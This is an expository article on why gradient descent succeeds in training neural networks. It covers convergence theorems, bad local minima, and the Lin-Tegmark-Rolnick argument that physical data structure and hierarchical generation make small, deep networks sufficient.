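# How the training data decide whether gradient descent succeeds on a neural network

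## What it means for training to go well

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the formula's outputs match a set of examples. Gradient descent starts from random weights, finds the small change that would reduce the error fastest, makes that change and repeats. This works well on photographs, text and speech, although theory gives little reason to expect it to. The search can stall at many settings of the weights, and for some learning problems no efficient method is known.

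Gradient descent may work well because real examples have structure that arbitrary examples lack, and this structure makes the search easy. Evaluating this explanation first requires defining "works well". The phrase can mean at least four different things, one of which requires no structure in the data.

### Networks, loss and gradient descent

A feedforward network passes an input vector $x$ through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function, the activation, to every entry:

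$$h_0=x,\qquad h_k=\sigma_k(W_k h_{k-1})\quad\text{for }k=1,\dots,L,\qquad f(x;w)=h_L.$$

Here $h_k$ is the output of layer $k$, $W_k$ is its weight matrix, $\sigma_k$ is its activation, and $w$ is all the weights together. The depth $L$ is the number of layers. The width of a layer is the number of entries in its output, and each entry is called a unit, or neuron. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, to each unit before the activation, as Telgarsky (2021) does in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*. The most common activation is ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With a single input number, the graph of one ReLU unit is flat on one side of a bend and sloped on the other, and the graph of a sum of units is a series of connected line segments with one bend per unit.

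The loss measures the mismatch with the examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$. A typical choice is the mean squared error, $J(w)=\frac1n\sum_i (f(x_i;w)-y_i)^2$. The gradient $\nabla J(w)$ lists how fast the loss rises as each weight grows, so gradient descent steps the other way:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\nabla J(w_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. One such step costs roughly the number of examples times the number of weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) cuts the cost by averaging the gradient over a small random batch of examples at each step.

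The data have two parts, the input distribution and the target function, and conditions on one are very different from conditions on the other. The input distribution is the probability distribution that the inputs $x$ come from, without their labels. The target function assigns the correct label to each input. For example, "photographs have smooth regions and sharp edges" describes the input distribution, while "whether the picture shows a cat depends on a few local features" describes the target function.

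Theorems often assume isotropic inputs, which have the same spread in every direction, like a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Real inputs rarely look like this, but whitening brings them closer. If the inputs have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the change of coordinates $z=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$ gives them mean zero and identity covariance. This equalises the spread but need not make the inputs Gaussian. For example, the four points $(\pm\sqrt2,0)$ and $(0,\pm\sqrt2)$ are already white, but they all lie on the axes, unlike points drawn from a Gaussian.

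### Four meanings of "well behaved"

When people say that training is well behaved, they may mean any of these:

- (a) The gradient goes to zero, so the weights approach a stationary point, a setting where the gradient vanishes.
- (b) The training loss reaches zero, or at least its lowest possible value. This is global convergence.
- (c) The error on new examples becomes low, with a number of samples and steps that grows only polynomially with the input dimension. The target is then learnable.
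- (d) The steps are stable and reasonably fast.

A vanishing gradient does not give zero training loss, and six points are enough to show it. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, took the points $(-1,5)$, $(0,0)$, $(1,-1)$, $(10,-3)$, $(11,-4)$, $(12,-5)$ and a network with two ReLU units. The function $\max(0,-5x+1)-\max(0,x-8)-1$ passes through all six. (The paper has $-1$ in place of $+1$ as the second unit's inner weight, a misprint.) So a perfect fit is representable: some setting of the weights achieves it. Now consider

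$$\max(0,-3x+\tfrac{13}{3})-\max(0,x-10)-3.$$

This setting of the weights fits the three points on the right exactly and misses the three on the left, with squared errors that add up to $8/3$. No nearby setting does better. After any small change to the weights, the first unit is still active on all three left-hand points and the second is still off there, so the network's output across them is still a straight line, and no straight line can bring their total squared error below $8/3$. Gradient descent that reaches this setting therefore stays there.

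Networks with smooth activations can also have bad local minima. On one ten-point dataset, a small network of sigmoid units (a smooth S-shaped activation) has a true local minimum that classifies only 40% of the points correctly, while another setting of the weights gets 80%. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) shows that once a dataset has more than two points, bad local minima exist for almost all networks, whatever the width and depth. The important question is therefore whether training reaches them.

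Zero training loss does not guarantee low error on new examples. Suppose the inputs have 30 coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the training set has a million distinct examples with labels $\pm1$. The network has one hidden unit per example, and unit $i$ computes $\max(0,\,x\cdot x_i-29)$. That unit outputs 1 on its own example and 0 on every other possible input, because the inner product $x\cdot x_i$ is 30 when $x=x_i$ and at most 28 otherwise. Gradient descent trains only the output weights $a_i$, starting from zero. The loss is $\frac1n\sum_i(a_i-y_i)^2$, so a single step with $\eta=n/2$ sets every $a_i$ to $y_i$ and brings the loss to zero. The network still outputs zero on 99.9% of the roughly 1.07 billion possible inputs.

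If the labels were chosen by flipping a coin for each input, no learner could do better than guessing on unseen inputs. If the label is the input's first coordinate, a linear model can recover the rule from 30 suitable examples, but this network still fails. Failure can therefore be due to the data in one case and the network in the other, and the same distinction matters when explaining why training succeeds.

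Stable training can still be slow, even on a loss with one minimum and no traps. On the loss $J(u,v)=\frac12(100u^2+v^2)$, each step multiplies $u$ by $1-100\eta$, so gradient descent converges only if $\eta<0.02$, and at such step sizes $v$ shrinks by less than 2% per step. Beneventano, in *Training Neural Networks*, likewise separates the two classical requirements. Stable steps make the loss go down, and some further property, such as convexity, makes going down lead to a good solution.

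It also matters whether "lowest possible loss" means exactly the minimum or close to it. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, proved a result for ReLU networks that are too small for their dataset, so that even the best weights leave some training loss. In this case, SGD, Adam (a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight) and several related methods fail to reach the global minimum, with a probability that tends to one as the network grows. The only assumption about the inputs is that no two coincide. The result does not rule out training that ends close to the minimum, which is what practitioners care about.

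### A vanishing gradient needs no condition on the dataset

The classical argument that gradient descent drives the gradient to zero assumes that the loss $J$ is Lipschitz smooth, meaning that $\|\nabla J(u)-\nabla J(v)\|\le \ell\,\|u-v\|$ for some constant $\ell$. If the step size $\eta$ is at most $1/\ell$, each step lowers the loss by at least $\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla J\|^2$. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the smallest squared gradient norm among the first $T$ steps is at most $2J(w_0)/(\eta T)$. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) give a textbook version of the result in *Mathematics of Data Science*.

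Neural networks violate the assumption that the curvature of the loss has an upper limit. For the two-layer network $f(x)=w_2w_1x$ with the single example $x=1$, $y=1$, the loss is $(w_2w_1-1)^2$. Its curvature in the direction of $w_1$ is $2w_2^2$, which grows without limit as $w_2$ grows.

Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, found a replacement that holds for feedforward networks of any width and depth, on any dataset and from any starting point. Their assumptions concern only the activation and the loss:

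- The activation grows at most linearly, has a bounded slope, and its slope changes at a bounded rate. Linear, tanh, sigmoid, softplus, GELU and SiLU activations qualify (the last two are smoothed versions of ReLU). ReLU does not, because its slope jumps at zero.
- The loss on each example is never negative, and its derivative with respect to the network's output changes at a bounded rate. Squared error and binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, qualify.

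From these they derive what they call double polynomial smoothness. Between any two settings of the weights, the gradient changes by at most the distance between them, times a polynomial of degree $2L-2$ in the sizes of the two settings, times a factor that depends on the current loss. In other words, the landscape may get sharper as the weights grow, but only at a known polynomial rate. This suggests a step size that shrinks to match:

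$$\eta_t=\frac{1}{\rho\,\bigl(1+\sqrt{J(W_t)}\bigr)\sum_{i=0}^{2L-2}\|W_t\|^i},$$

where $W_t$ collects all the weights at step $t$, and $\rho$ is a constant that depends on depth, width, the activation, the loss function and the largest entry of any input.

The rest of the proof is bookkeeping on how fast the weights can grow. With this step size the loss falls at every step by at least $\frac{\eta_t}{2L}\|\nabla J(W_t)\|^2$. Adding up the steps gives

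$$\min_{t<T}\|\nabla J(W_t)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2L\,J(W_0)}{\sum_{t<T}\eta_t}.$$

The bound is useful only if the step sizes sum to infinity, which might not happen if the weights grew too fast. Mu and Klabjan show by induction that $\|W_t\|^{2L-2}$ grows no faster than $t^{(L-1)/L}$. The step sizes therefore shrink no faster than $t^{-(L-1)/L}$, their sum grows at least like $T^{1/L}$, and the smallest squared gradient norm is $O(1/T^{1/L})$.

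This rate worsens quickly with depth. Making the bound ten times smaller takes $10^L$ times as many steps for a network with $L$ layers, which is 100 times as many for two layers, 10,000 times for four and 100 million times for eight. If the weights stay within a fixed radius, a constant step size recovers the classical $O(1/T)$ rate, and ten times as many steps are enough at any depth. Nobody knows whether training can actually be this slow or whether the slow rate is an artifact of the proof.

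The constant is also very large. For a four-layer tanh network with binary cross-entropy loss, trained on small colour images with 3,072 input values scaled to lie between $-1$ and $1$, $\rho$ is at least $2^{11}\cdot3072\cdot4^5$, or about 6.4 billion, and the prescribed step size is below $10^{-9}$. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of such images, Mu and Klabjan replaced the constants with a tunable number and kept only the dependence on weights and loss. This rule did better than constant step sizes between 0.05 and 0.1. The result supports the form of the rule but does not test the theorem, because the theorem covers full gradients and a single output, while the experiments used random batches and ten classes.

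The theorem doesn't determine where the weights end up, and it applies from any starting point, including bad ones. For example, suppose $f(x)=w_2\tanh(w_1x)$, the setting $w_1=w_2=1$ fits the labels perfectly, and gradient descent starts at $w_1=w_2=0$. The gradient there is exactly zero, so the weights never move. The theorem holds trivially at the first step, but the loss stays at its initial value.

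The stationary point may also lie at infinity. The gradient of $\log(1+e^{-w})$ approaches zero as $w$ grows but is never zero at any finite $w$. The loss in that example also approaches zero, but in other cases it can level off above zero. Mu and Klabjan trained two-layer and deeper networks whose layers shared one set of weights, and the two-layer network levelled off at a higher loss than all the others. When they extended its training from 100 to 1,000 passes through the data, its weights kept growing while the loss stayed flat.

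*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026), from two months earlier, reaches a stronger conclusion under stronger assumptions. It covers transformers as well as feedforward networks, and also proves convergence to the neighbourhood of a stationary point. The labels can be anything, but the inputs must come from a joint probability density, and one layer must be wider than the number of samples times the dimension, which is more than 150 million units for 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each. Under these conditions, Wang shows that every stationary point outside a negligible set of weights is a global minimum. This does not guarantee zero training loss, because the weights can drift towards the negligible set during training. Other theorems do prove convergence to zero loss, but they need stronger assumptions about the inputs.

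### Three strengths of the hypothesis

Świrszcz and colleagues proposed in 2016 that "the learning is only well behaved conditioned on the structure of the data". They credited a similar view to Henry Lin and Max Tegmark, and contrasted it with the idea that size alone makes networks easy to train, because in high dimensions nearly all stationary points with high loss are saddles, where some direction still lowers the loss. The proposal has three versions that differ in strength, and some have much more evidence than others.

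**Data structure matters.** The weakest version of this claim is that the same network trains well on some data and badly on others. The 2016 paper tests this in a small experiment with XOR, a classic problem of four points in a plane whose two classes no straight line separates. It moves the four points to make a "flattened" XOR and trains networks with four sigmoid units from random starts. Adam solved ordinary XOR in 100% of runs and the flattened one in 2%. Plain gradient descent solved both every time, so the effect depends on both the data and the optimizer.

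If all we know about a target is that it does not change too abruptly, the error on new examples falls only as $P^{-1/d}$ with $P$ examples in $d$ dimensions, according to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025). Halving the error then takes $2^d$ times as many examples, which is about a billion times as many for $d=30$. Networks do far better than that on images with thousands of dimensions, so those images and their labels must be special in some way. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists explaining how they are special as an open direction.

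**No guarantee of zero training loss, or of low error on new examples, holds without assumptions on the data.** If the same input appears twice, once with label 0 and once with label 1, no function fits both, and the mean squared error on the pair is at least $1/4$. Wang's density condition excludes such repeats with probability one. For new examples, no learner can achieve low error on the coin-flip labels above. These cases leave open how much more one has to assume. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) criticizes classical learning theory for proving worst-case bounds with no assumption on the distribution, when real images follow very specific ones. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that a good input distribution can make a worst-case problem tractable, and an arbitrary one can make even a simple target hard. The need for such assumptions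 does not extend to guarantees that the gradient vanishes, which Mu and Klabjan prove without them.

**Data matter more than architecture.** A defensible reading is that, among the networks and datasets people actually use, changing the data changes the outcome of training more than changing the network does. Neither of the weaker versions implies this. The architecture still matters, since the million-unit network above failed on a target as simple as reading off the first coordinate. Testing the claim means varying either the data or the network while holding the other fixed, and agreeing beforehand on which of the four outcomes to measure.

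## The "cheap learning" argument of Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick

The view that Świrszcz and colleagues credited to Henry Lin and Max Tegmark is an argument from physics. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016), they asked how a network with a few million weights can classify photographs when the number of possible functions on photographs is astronomically large. They called learning "cheap" when it needs few parameters. David Rolnick joined them for the 2017 journal version, which proves a theorem about depth that they had only conjectured in 2016.

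The main argument has four premises:

1. Almost every function is too complicated for a network of feasible size.
2. The ideal classifier is a simple operation applied to $-\ln p(x|y)$, the negative log-probability of an input $x$ given its label $y$. Physicists call this quantity the Hamiltonian.
3. In physics, Hamiltonians are usually polynomials of low degree in which only neighbouring variables interact and the same terms repeat everywhere.
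4. Small networks can compute such polynomials.

If all four hold, data from physical processes belong to the tiny class that small networks can represent. A separate argument explains why deep networks do better than shallow ones.

### Almost every function is too large to store

An input of $n$ bits can take $2^n$ values, and a yes-or-no function assigns an answer to each, so there are $2^{2^n}$ such functions. Weights stored in $B$ bits can describe at most $2^B$ networks, so a typical function needs about $2^n$ bits. With $n=30$, a million 32-bit weights allow at most $2^{32\text{ million}}$ networks, but there are about $2^{1{,}074\text{ million}}$ functions. Above 260 input bits, a typical function needs more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

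Allowing the network to be wrong on 10% of the inputs barely helps, because a typical function still needs about 53% of the $2^n$ bits.

There are $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 brightness levels, and an arbitrary classifier would have to list a probability for each one. A network needs a number of parameters closer to $256\times1{,}000{,}000$. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick call replacing exponentiation with multiplication a "swindle", and the rest of their argument explains why it works.

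The counting argument is undisputed, but it shows only that the functions people want must be exceptional, not in what way. It also covers behaviour on every possible input, whereas real inputs come from a distribution that almost never produces most of them, so a network can be wrong on those with almost no effect on its average error. Ignoring the unlikely inputs doesn't by itself make the task small, because random yes-or-no labels on a million photographs still take a million bits to store.

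### A classifier is a softmax of the Hamiltonian

Bayes' rule turns the probability of an input given its label into the probability of a label given the input:

$$p(y|x)=\frac{p(x|y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x|y')\,p(y')}.$$

Write $H_y(x)=-\ln p(x|y)$ for the Hamiltonian and $\mu_y=-\ln p(y)$ for the rarity of the label. Then

$$p(y|x)=\frac{e^{-[H_y(x)+\mu_y]}}{\sum_{y'}e^{-[H_{y'}(x)+\mu_{y'}]}}.$$

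Softmax, the usual last layer of a classifier, exponentiates a list of numbers and divides each result by their total. So a network that can compute $H_y(x)$ for each label needs only a softmax layer on top, with the $\mu_y$ as its biases.

This is an identity, so it holds for any data. It moves the question from the target function to the input distribution. If pictures of cats and pictures of dogs each have a simple distribution, then the rule for telling them apart is simple too.

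Simple Hamiltonians are enough for a simple classifier but not necessary, because only differences between Hamiltonians matter. Suppose $x$ is a single number, drawn with equal chance from a Gaussian with mean $+1$ or one with mean $-1$, both with variance 1. Each Hamiltonian contains the term $x^2/2$, which cancels, and the probability of the label "$+1$" is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$. A very complicated term would cancel in the same way if it were common to all the labels.

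### Low degree, locality and symmetry

A smooth Hamiltonian can be expanded as a power series,

$$H(x)=h+\sum_i h_i x_i+\sum_{i\le j}h_{ij}x_ix_j+\sum_{i\le j\le k}h_{ijk}x_ix_jx_k+\cdots,$$

which has $(n+d)!/(n!\,d!)$ terms up to degree $d$. For $n=1{,}000$ and $d=4$ that is about 42 billion. Three properties common in physics cut the number down.

The Hamiltonian is usually a polynomial of low degree. The Standard Model of particle physics has a Hamiltonian of degree four, and the usual descriptions of fluids, electromagnetism and magnets have degrees between two and four. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick offer several reasons. Taylor's theorem makes a low-degree polynomial accurate for small disturbances. High-degree terms tend to become negligible when only large-scale quantities are observed. The central limit theorem makes many distributions roughly Gaussian, and a Gaussian has a Hamiltonian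 of degree two.

Interactions are also local, meaning that things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, so almost all the coefficients are zero. Finally, symmetry makes many of the remaining coefficients equal, because if the laws are the same at every place and time, the terms are too.

Their example is a microphone that measures air pressure at $n$ successive moments. Take $n=1{,}000$. A general Hamiltonian of degree two has $(n+1)(n+2)/2=501{,}501$ coefficients. If each sample interacts only with its neighbours, $2n=2{,}000$ remain. If the rules don't change over the course of the recording, three remain. (The last two figures leave out the linear terms, which vanish if pressure means the deviation from its average. Keeping them gives 3,000 and 4.)

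The Hamiltonian with these three coefficients is $c+a\sum_i x_i^2+b\sum_i x_ix_{i+1}$, which describes Gaussian noise with short-range correlations. A recording drawn from this distribution would sound like filtered hiss. The example shows how quickly the assumptions reduce the number of coefficients, but it is not a model of speech or music.

### Multiplying with four neurons

To compute a polynomial, a network has to add and multiply. Adding is what each unit already does with its inputs. Multiplying takes four neurons, and the derivation needs only a Taylor expansion of the activation around zero:

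$$\sigma(z)=\sigma_0+\sigma_1z+\sigma_2z^2+\sigma_3z^3+\sigma_4z^4+\cdots,\qquad \sigma_2\ne0.$$

(If $\sigma_2$ is zero at the origin, as it is for the sigmoid, a bias can shift the input to a point where the curve bends.) To multiply $u$ and $v$, give four neurons the inputs $u+v$, $-u-v$, $u-v$ and $-u+v$. The inputs form two pairs with opposite signs, and adding the outputs of such a pair cancels the odd powers:

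$$g(z)=\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=2\sigma_0+2\sigma_2z^2+2\sigma_4z^4+\cdots$$

The first pair gives $g(u+v)$ and the second gives $g(u-v)$. Subtracting removes $\sigma_0$, and $(u+v)^2-(u-v)^2=4uv$, so

$$\frac{g(u+v)-g(u-v)}{8\sigma_2}=uv\left[1+\frac{2\sigma_4}{\sigma_2}(u^2+v^2)+\cdots\right].$$

The relative error shrinks with the square of the inputs. The network can therefore shrink both inputs by a factor $\lambda$, multiply, and scale the result up by $1/\lambda^2$. As $\lambda\to0$ the multiplication becomes exact. (The 2016 text has $\lambda\to\infty$, a slip that its own diagram corrects.)

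For the softplus activation, $\ln(1+e^z)$, the constant $8\sigma_2$ equals 1. Multiplying 2 by 3 then gives:

| Scaling $\lambda$ | Output of the gate | Output weights, $1/\lambda^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.39 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5.94 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 5.9994 | 10,000 |

A network of fixed size can therefore approximate a given polynomial to any accuracy, with slightly more than four neurons per multiplication. The older universal approximation theorems guarantee only that some network reaches each accuracy, and that network may have to grow as the required accuracy increases. For the recording with three coefficients, the 1,999 multiplications take about 8,000 neurons, arranged in copies of the same few gates.

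Reducing the error requires larger output weights. At $\lambda=0.01$ the four neurons each output about 0.7, and the gate computes its answer from a combined difference of 0.0006 between them. At $\lambda=0.0001$ that difference is about the smallest step that 32-bit arithmetic can represent near 0.7, so the gate stops working.

The construction also fails for ReLU, which has no curvature. With ReLU, the same four-neuron circuit outputs $|u+v|-|u-v|$, which is 4 rather than 6 when $u=2$ and $v=3$, and rescaling doesn't fix this. Rolnick and Tegmark point out in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* (2017) that the fixed-size result is false for ReLU, since a function made of straight pieces needs more pieces to follow a curve more closely.

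Multiplication is easier when the inputs are bits. A product of bits is 1 exactly when all of them are 1, so a single steep sigmoid neuron can multiply any number of them by checking whether their sum has reached its maximum. But every function of bits is a polynomial, so only the assumptions of low degree, locality and symmetry narrow the class of functions.

### Do photographs, music and text inherit the simplicity of physics?

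This is the weakest point in the argument, and Lin and Tegmark concede much of it. Even if a very simple Hamiltonian generates the data, the distribution of the recorded variables will generally be complicated when others go unrecorded. If people observe generic functions of the variables instead of the variables themselves, the result will generally be "a mess". Lin and Tegmark write that whether locality holds has to be settled case by case. They claim only that simple Hamiltonians are more common than one would naively guess.

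A small example shows how much damage one missing variable does. Take twenty variables $x_i=\pm1$ and one more, $s=\pm1$, which interacts with all of them through $H(x,s)=-Js\,(x_1+\dots+x_{20})$. This has degree two and twenty terms. Now suppose nobody records $s$. Writing $S$ for the sum of the $x_i$, and summing the probability over both values of $s$, gives

$$H(x)=-\ln\bigl(2\cosh(JS)\bigr).$$

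Written as a polynomial, this generally has 524,288 terms, because it contains products of every even number of variables up to all twenty. But it equals $JS-\text{softplus}(2JS)$, which a network can compute with one softplus neuron and a linear term. The concession therefore weakens the premise about polynomials more than it weakens the conclusion about networks. This example doesn't establish the conclusion in general, because nobody knows a comparable shortcut when many unrecorded variables interact with one another.

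A direct test of locality is to measure how the mutual information between two symbols in a sequence, the number of bits one reveals about the other, changes with the distance between them. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, did this for English and French text, 5,727 notes of a Bach partita and 178 million base pairs of a human chromosome. In all of these, the information falls roughly as a power of the distance.

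A Hamiltonian with only nearest-neighbour terms along a line cannot do this. It describes a Markov chain, in which each symbol depends only on the one before, and they prove that the information in a Markov chain can't fall as a power law. It typically falls exponentially. Adding hidden states doesn't change this. A longer memory works in theory, but a memory of 1,000 symbols over a four-letter alphabet needs about $10^{602}$ parameters. So text lacks the locality that reduced the recording's coefficients from 501,501 to 2,000.

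Such a power law might still come from something local. In a flat magnet at its critical temperature, atoms interact only with their nearest neighbours, but correlations along a single row follow the same kind of power law because the row's atoms are also linked through the rest of the plane. A recursive grammar also produces power laws. In the toy version, a speaker draws one symbol, replaces it with $q$ new ones, replaces each of those with $q$ more, and so on. With $q=2$, two symbols 1,000 places apart are typically about 20 steps apart in the tree. If each step preserves nine tenths of the correlation, 20 steps leave 12% of it, while 1,000 steps along a chain would leave about $10^{-46}$.

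This supports the part of the argument about hierarchy but weakens the part about locality. The support is modest because a matching decay curve doesn't show that a grammar of this kind produced the text, and much of the long-range information in the samples seems to come from poems in the French text and markup in the Wikipedia text.

Researchers can now estimate the Hamiltonian for photographs. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) trains a network to output $-\ln p$ for images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The most probable images show single objects on plain backgrounds, and the least probable are dense textures. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) cites separate work by Guth and colleagues, which found that $-\ln p$ varies widely across ImageNet and has a roughly Gumbel-shaped (lopsided) distribution.

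A Hamiltonian of degree two would give a different result. For any Gaussian over 4,096 pixels, whatever its correlations, $-\ln p$ has a mean of 2,048 plus a constant, a standard deviation of only 45, and an almost symmetric distribution. Photographs are therefore not well described by a single quadratic Hamiltonian. However, a network of feasible size did learn a usable approximation to the real Hamiltonian, as the argument requires.

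The premise also cannot be checked by looking inside a trained network. Lin and Tegmark warn that even when the true Hamiltonian is a low-degree polynomial, the weights may not reveal this, because data are limited, perfect accuracy needs infinite weights, and SGD often misses the global minimum.

### Data that come from a chain of simple steps

The argument so far doesn't require a deep network. The case for depth starts from the observation that much data is generated in stages. In cosmology, about ten parameters, such as the density of dark matter, determine the statistics of density fluctuations in the early universe (about $10^4$ numbers). These determine the pattern of the cosmic microwave background ($10^8$ numbers), which mixes with radio noise from our galaxy in sky maps ($10^9$). A satellite turns those maps into raw measurements ($10^{12}$). In a simplified model of photography,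 one bit specifies whether the animal is a cat or a dog. This influences its colour, shape and posture, which determine an image. The image then gets a random position, size and background.

Each stage depends only on the one before, so its description can be short, and the description lengths add along the chain instead of multiplying. This resolves the "swindle" for the process that generates the data, but a classifier has to work in the opposite direction, inferring the bit from the image.

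Lin and Tegmark show that it can do so one stage at a time. The key notion is a sufficient statistic: a summary $T(x)$ of the data that keeps everything relevant to the unknown, so that $p(y|x)=p(y|T(x))$. It is minimal if every other sufficient statistic determines it, so that nothing superfluous is left. Call the stages $y_0\to y_1\to\dots\to y_n$, where $y_0$ is the label and $y_n$ is the input, and let $T_i$ be the minimal sufficient statistic of the input for stage $i$. Because the chain has no memory beyond one stage, the probability that stage $i$ has the value $a$, given the input $x=y_n$, is a sum over the possible values $b$ of the next stage:

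$$p(y_i=a\mid x)=\sum_b p(y_i=a\mid y_{i+1}=b)\;p(y_{i+1}=b\mid x).$$

The last factor depends on the input only through $T_{i+1}$, so $T_{i+1}$ is also sufficient for stage $i$. Since $T_i$ is minimal, it is a function of $T_{i+1}$. Applying this at every stage shows that the ideal classifier is a composition of $n+1$ functions that follow the chain in reverse order.

For example, suppose the label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, a hidden value is the label plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the input is 1,000 readings of the hidden value, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The average $m$ of the readings contains all the information they give about the hidden value, and the probability that the label is $+1$ given the readings is $1/(1+e^{-2m/1.001})$. This function of 1,000 variables can therefore be computed by averaging them and then applying a function of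 one variable.

The theorem guarantees that the functions exist, but not that they can be computed efficiently. For the microwave background, cosmologists have found good approximations to them, and the computation these require grows as $n$, $n^{3/2}$, $n^2$ and $n^3$ at the successive stages, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the stage. In other cases undoing a step is far harder than doing it. Multiplying two large prime numbers is simple, for example, but no one knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. So a short generative process doesn't by itself imply a small classifier, and Lin and Tegmark themselves call the claim that networks can implement the steps efficiently "plausible".

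### Why a single hidden layer is not enough

If the ideal classifier is a composition, a deep network can imitate it layer by layer. A shallow network of the same size might do the same job, and the 2017 version examines when it can't. It uses the term "no-flattening theorem" for a proof that a network with fewer layers must be larger to do the same job as a deep one.

Some of these theorems hold even for networks without activation functions. A $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ matrix of rank 10 is the product of a $1{,}000\times10$ and a $10\times1{,}000$ matrix, so two linear layers can apply it with 20,000 weights, while one layer needs a million. A more famous example is the Fourier transform, which takes $n^2$ weights as a single layer. The fast Fourier transform computes it as a stack of sparse layers with on the order of $n\log n$ weights.

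The main theorem concerns the product $x_1x_2\cdots x_n$ of real variables. For a smooth activation whose Taylor coefficients up to degree $n$ are all non-zero, one hidden layer can compute the product to any accuracy with $2^n$ neurons and can't do it with fewer. The construction generalises the four-neuron gate, with one neuron for each choice of signs $s_i=\pm1$:

$$x_1\cdots x_n\approx\frac{1}{2^n\,n!\,\sigma_n}\sum_{s}s_1\cdots s_n\,\sigma(s_1x_1+\cdots+s_nx_n).$$

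Any term of degree $n$ or less that lacks some variable $x_i$ appears once with $s_i=+1$ and once with $s_i=-1$, with opposite signs, so it cancels, leaving only the full product. For $n=2$ the formula is the gate above.

The proof that the layer needs at least $2^n$ neurons is short. Suppose a layer of $m$ neurons, with input weights $a_{ij}$, has the right Taylor expansion up to degree $n$. Differentiating the expansion with respect to every subset of the variables gives $2^n$ equations, one per subset $S$, in which neuron $j$ enters with the factor $A_{Sj}=\prod_{i\in S}a_{ij}$. If $m$ is less than $2^n$, the table $A$ has more rows than columns, so some nontrivial linear combination of its rows is zero. Substituting that combination into the equations gives a linear relation between different products of variables, such as $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_5$. No such relation exists, so $m$ must be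 at least $2^n$.

A tree of gates that multiplies the numbers in pairs avoids this exponential growth. For $n=20$, it uses 19 gates of four neurons each, or 76 neurons in five layers, plus two neurons that carry a leftover number forward when the count is odd. A single hidden layer needs $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ neurons. The tree works because the product has compositional sparsity, meaning that it can be broken into functions that each take only a few inputs, here two.

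The original theorem was about matching Taylor expansions. Rolnick and Tegmark proved that the same $2^n$ neurons are needed when the error is measured as the largest over a whole box of inputs. They also extended the gap between shallow and deep networks to sums of a moderate number of products. For 20 variables, their construction can multiply five groups of four in one hidden layer, with $5\times16=80$ neurons, and then multiply the five results in a second, with $2^5=32$. The total is 112 neurons, compared with $2^{20}$ for one hidden layer, so adding the second hidden layer achieves nearly all of the reduction that depth can give. They conjecture that $k$ hidden layers need about $2^{n^{1/k}}$ neurons, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

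They also trained networks of various depths and widths to multiply 20 numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The networks began to succeed at roughly the sizes the formula predicts, with tanh and also with ReLU, which the theory doesn't cover. This is evidence that gradient-based training can find a good approximation here, not merely that one exists. One caution is that they measured error by the average absolute difference. The product of 20 such numbers averages 1 but has a median of about 0.003, so rare large products dominate the average.

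The theorem gives little reason to prefer depth if Hamiltonians have low degree, as the argument assumes. A product of four variables needs 16 neurons in one hidden layer and 12 in a tree, so if real Hamiltonians stop at degree four, flattening them adds few neurons. The case for depth therefore depends on the hierarchy in the data, where a chain of simple steps can produce a polynomial of high degree. Five successive steps of degree two, for example, can reach degree 32. The case also applies to real-valued inputs rather than bits, since a single sigmoid neuron can multiply any number of bits.

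### The dispute with Schwab and Mehta over renormalization

Physicists have their own method for discarding detail in stages, the renormalization group. It replaces small blocks of variables by single coarser ones, works out the Hamiltonian of the coarser system, and repeats. The resemblance to a deep network is obvious, and Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, tried to make it precise. The networks in question were stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines, which model the probability of binary inputs $v$ with hidden binary units $h$. (The unrecorded variable $s$ in the example above is one such hidden unit.)

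A variational scheme due to the physicist Leo Kadanoff uses a function $T(v,h)$ to couple the original variables to the coarse ones. Mehta and Schwab set $T(v,h)=-E(v,h)+H(v)$, where $E$ is the energy function of the Boltzmann machine and $H$ is the Hamiltonian of the data. This choice gives the coarse variables the same Hamiltonian as the hidden units.

Lin and Tegmark objected that preserving the free energy, the number $-\ln\sum_v e^{-H(v)}$, doesn't preserve the probability distribution. A version of their counterexample needs only one visible bit. Let $v$ be 0 or 1, with $H=0$ for both, so that each value has probability $1/2$ and the sum is 2. Add a hidden bit $h$ and give each pair $(v,h)$ the weight $3/4$ if $v=0$ and $1/4$ if $v=1$. The four weights still add up to 2, so the free energy is unchanged, but $v=0$ now has probability $3/4$.

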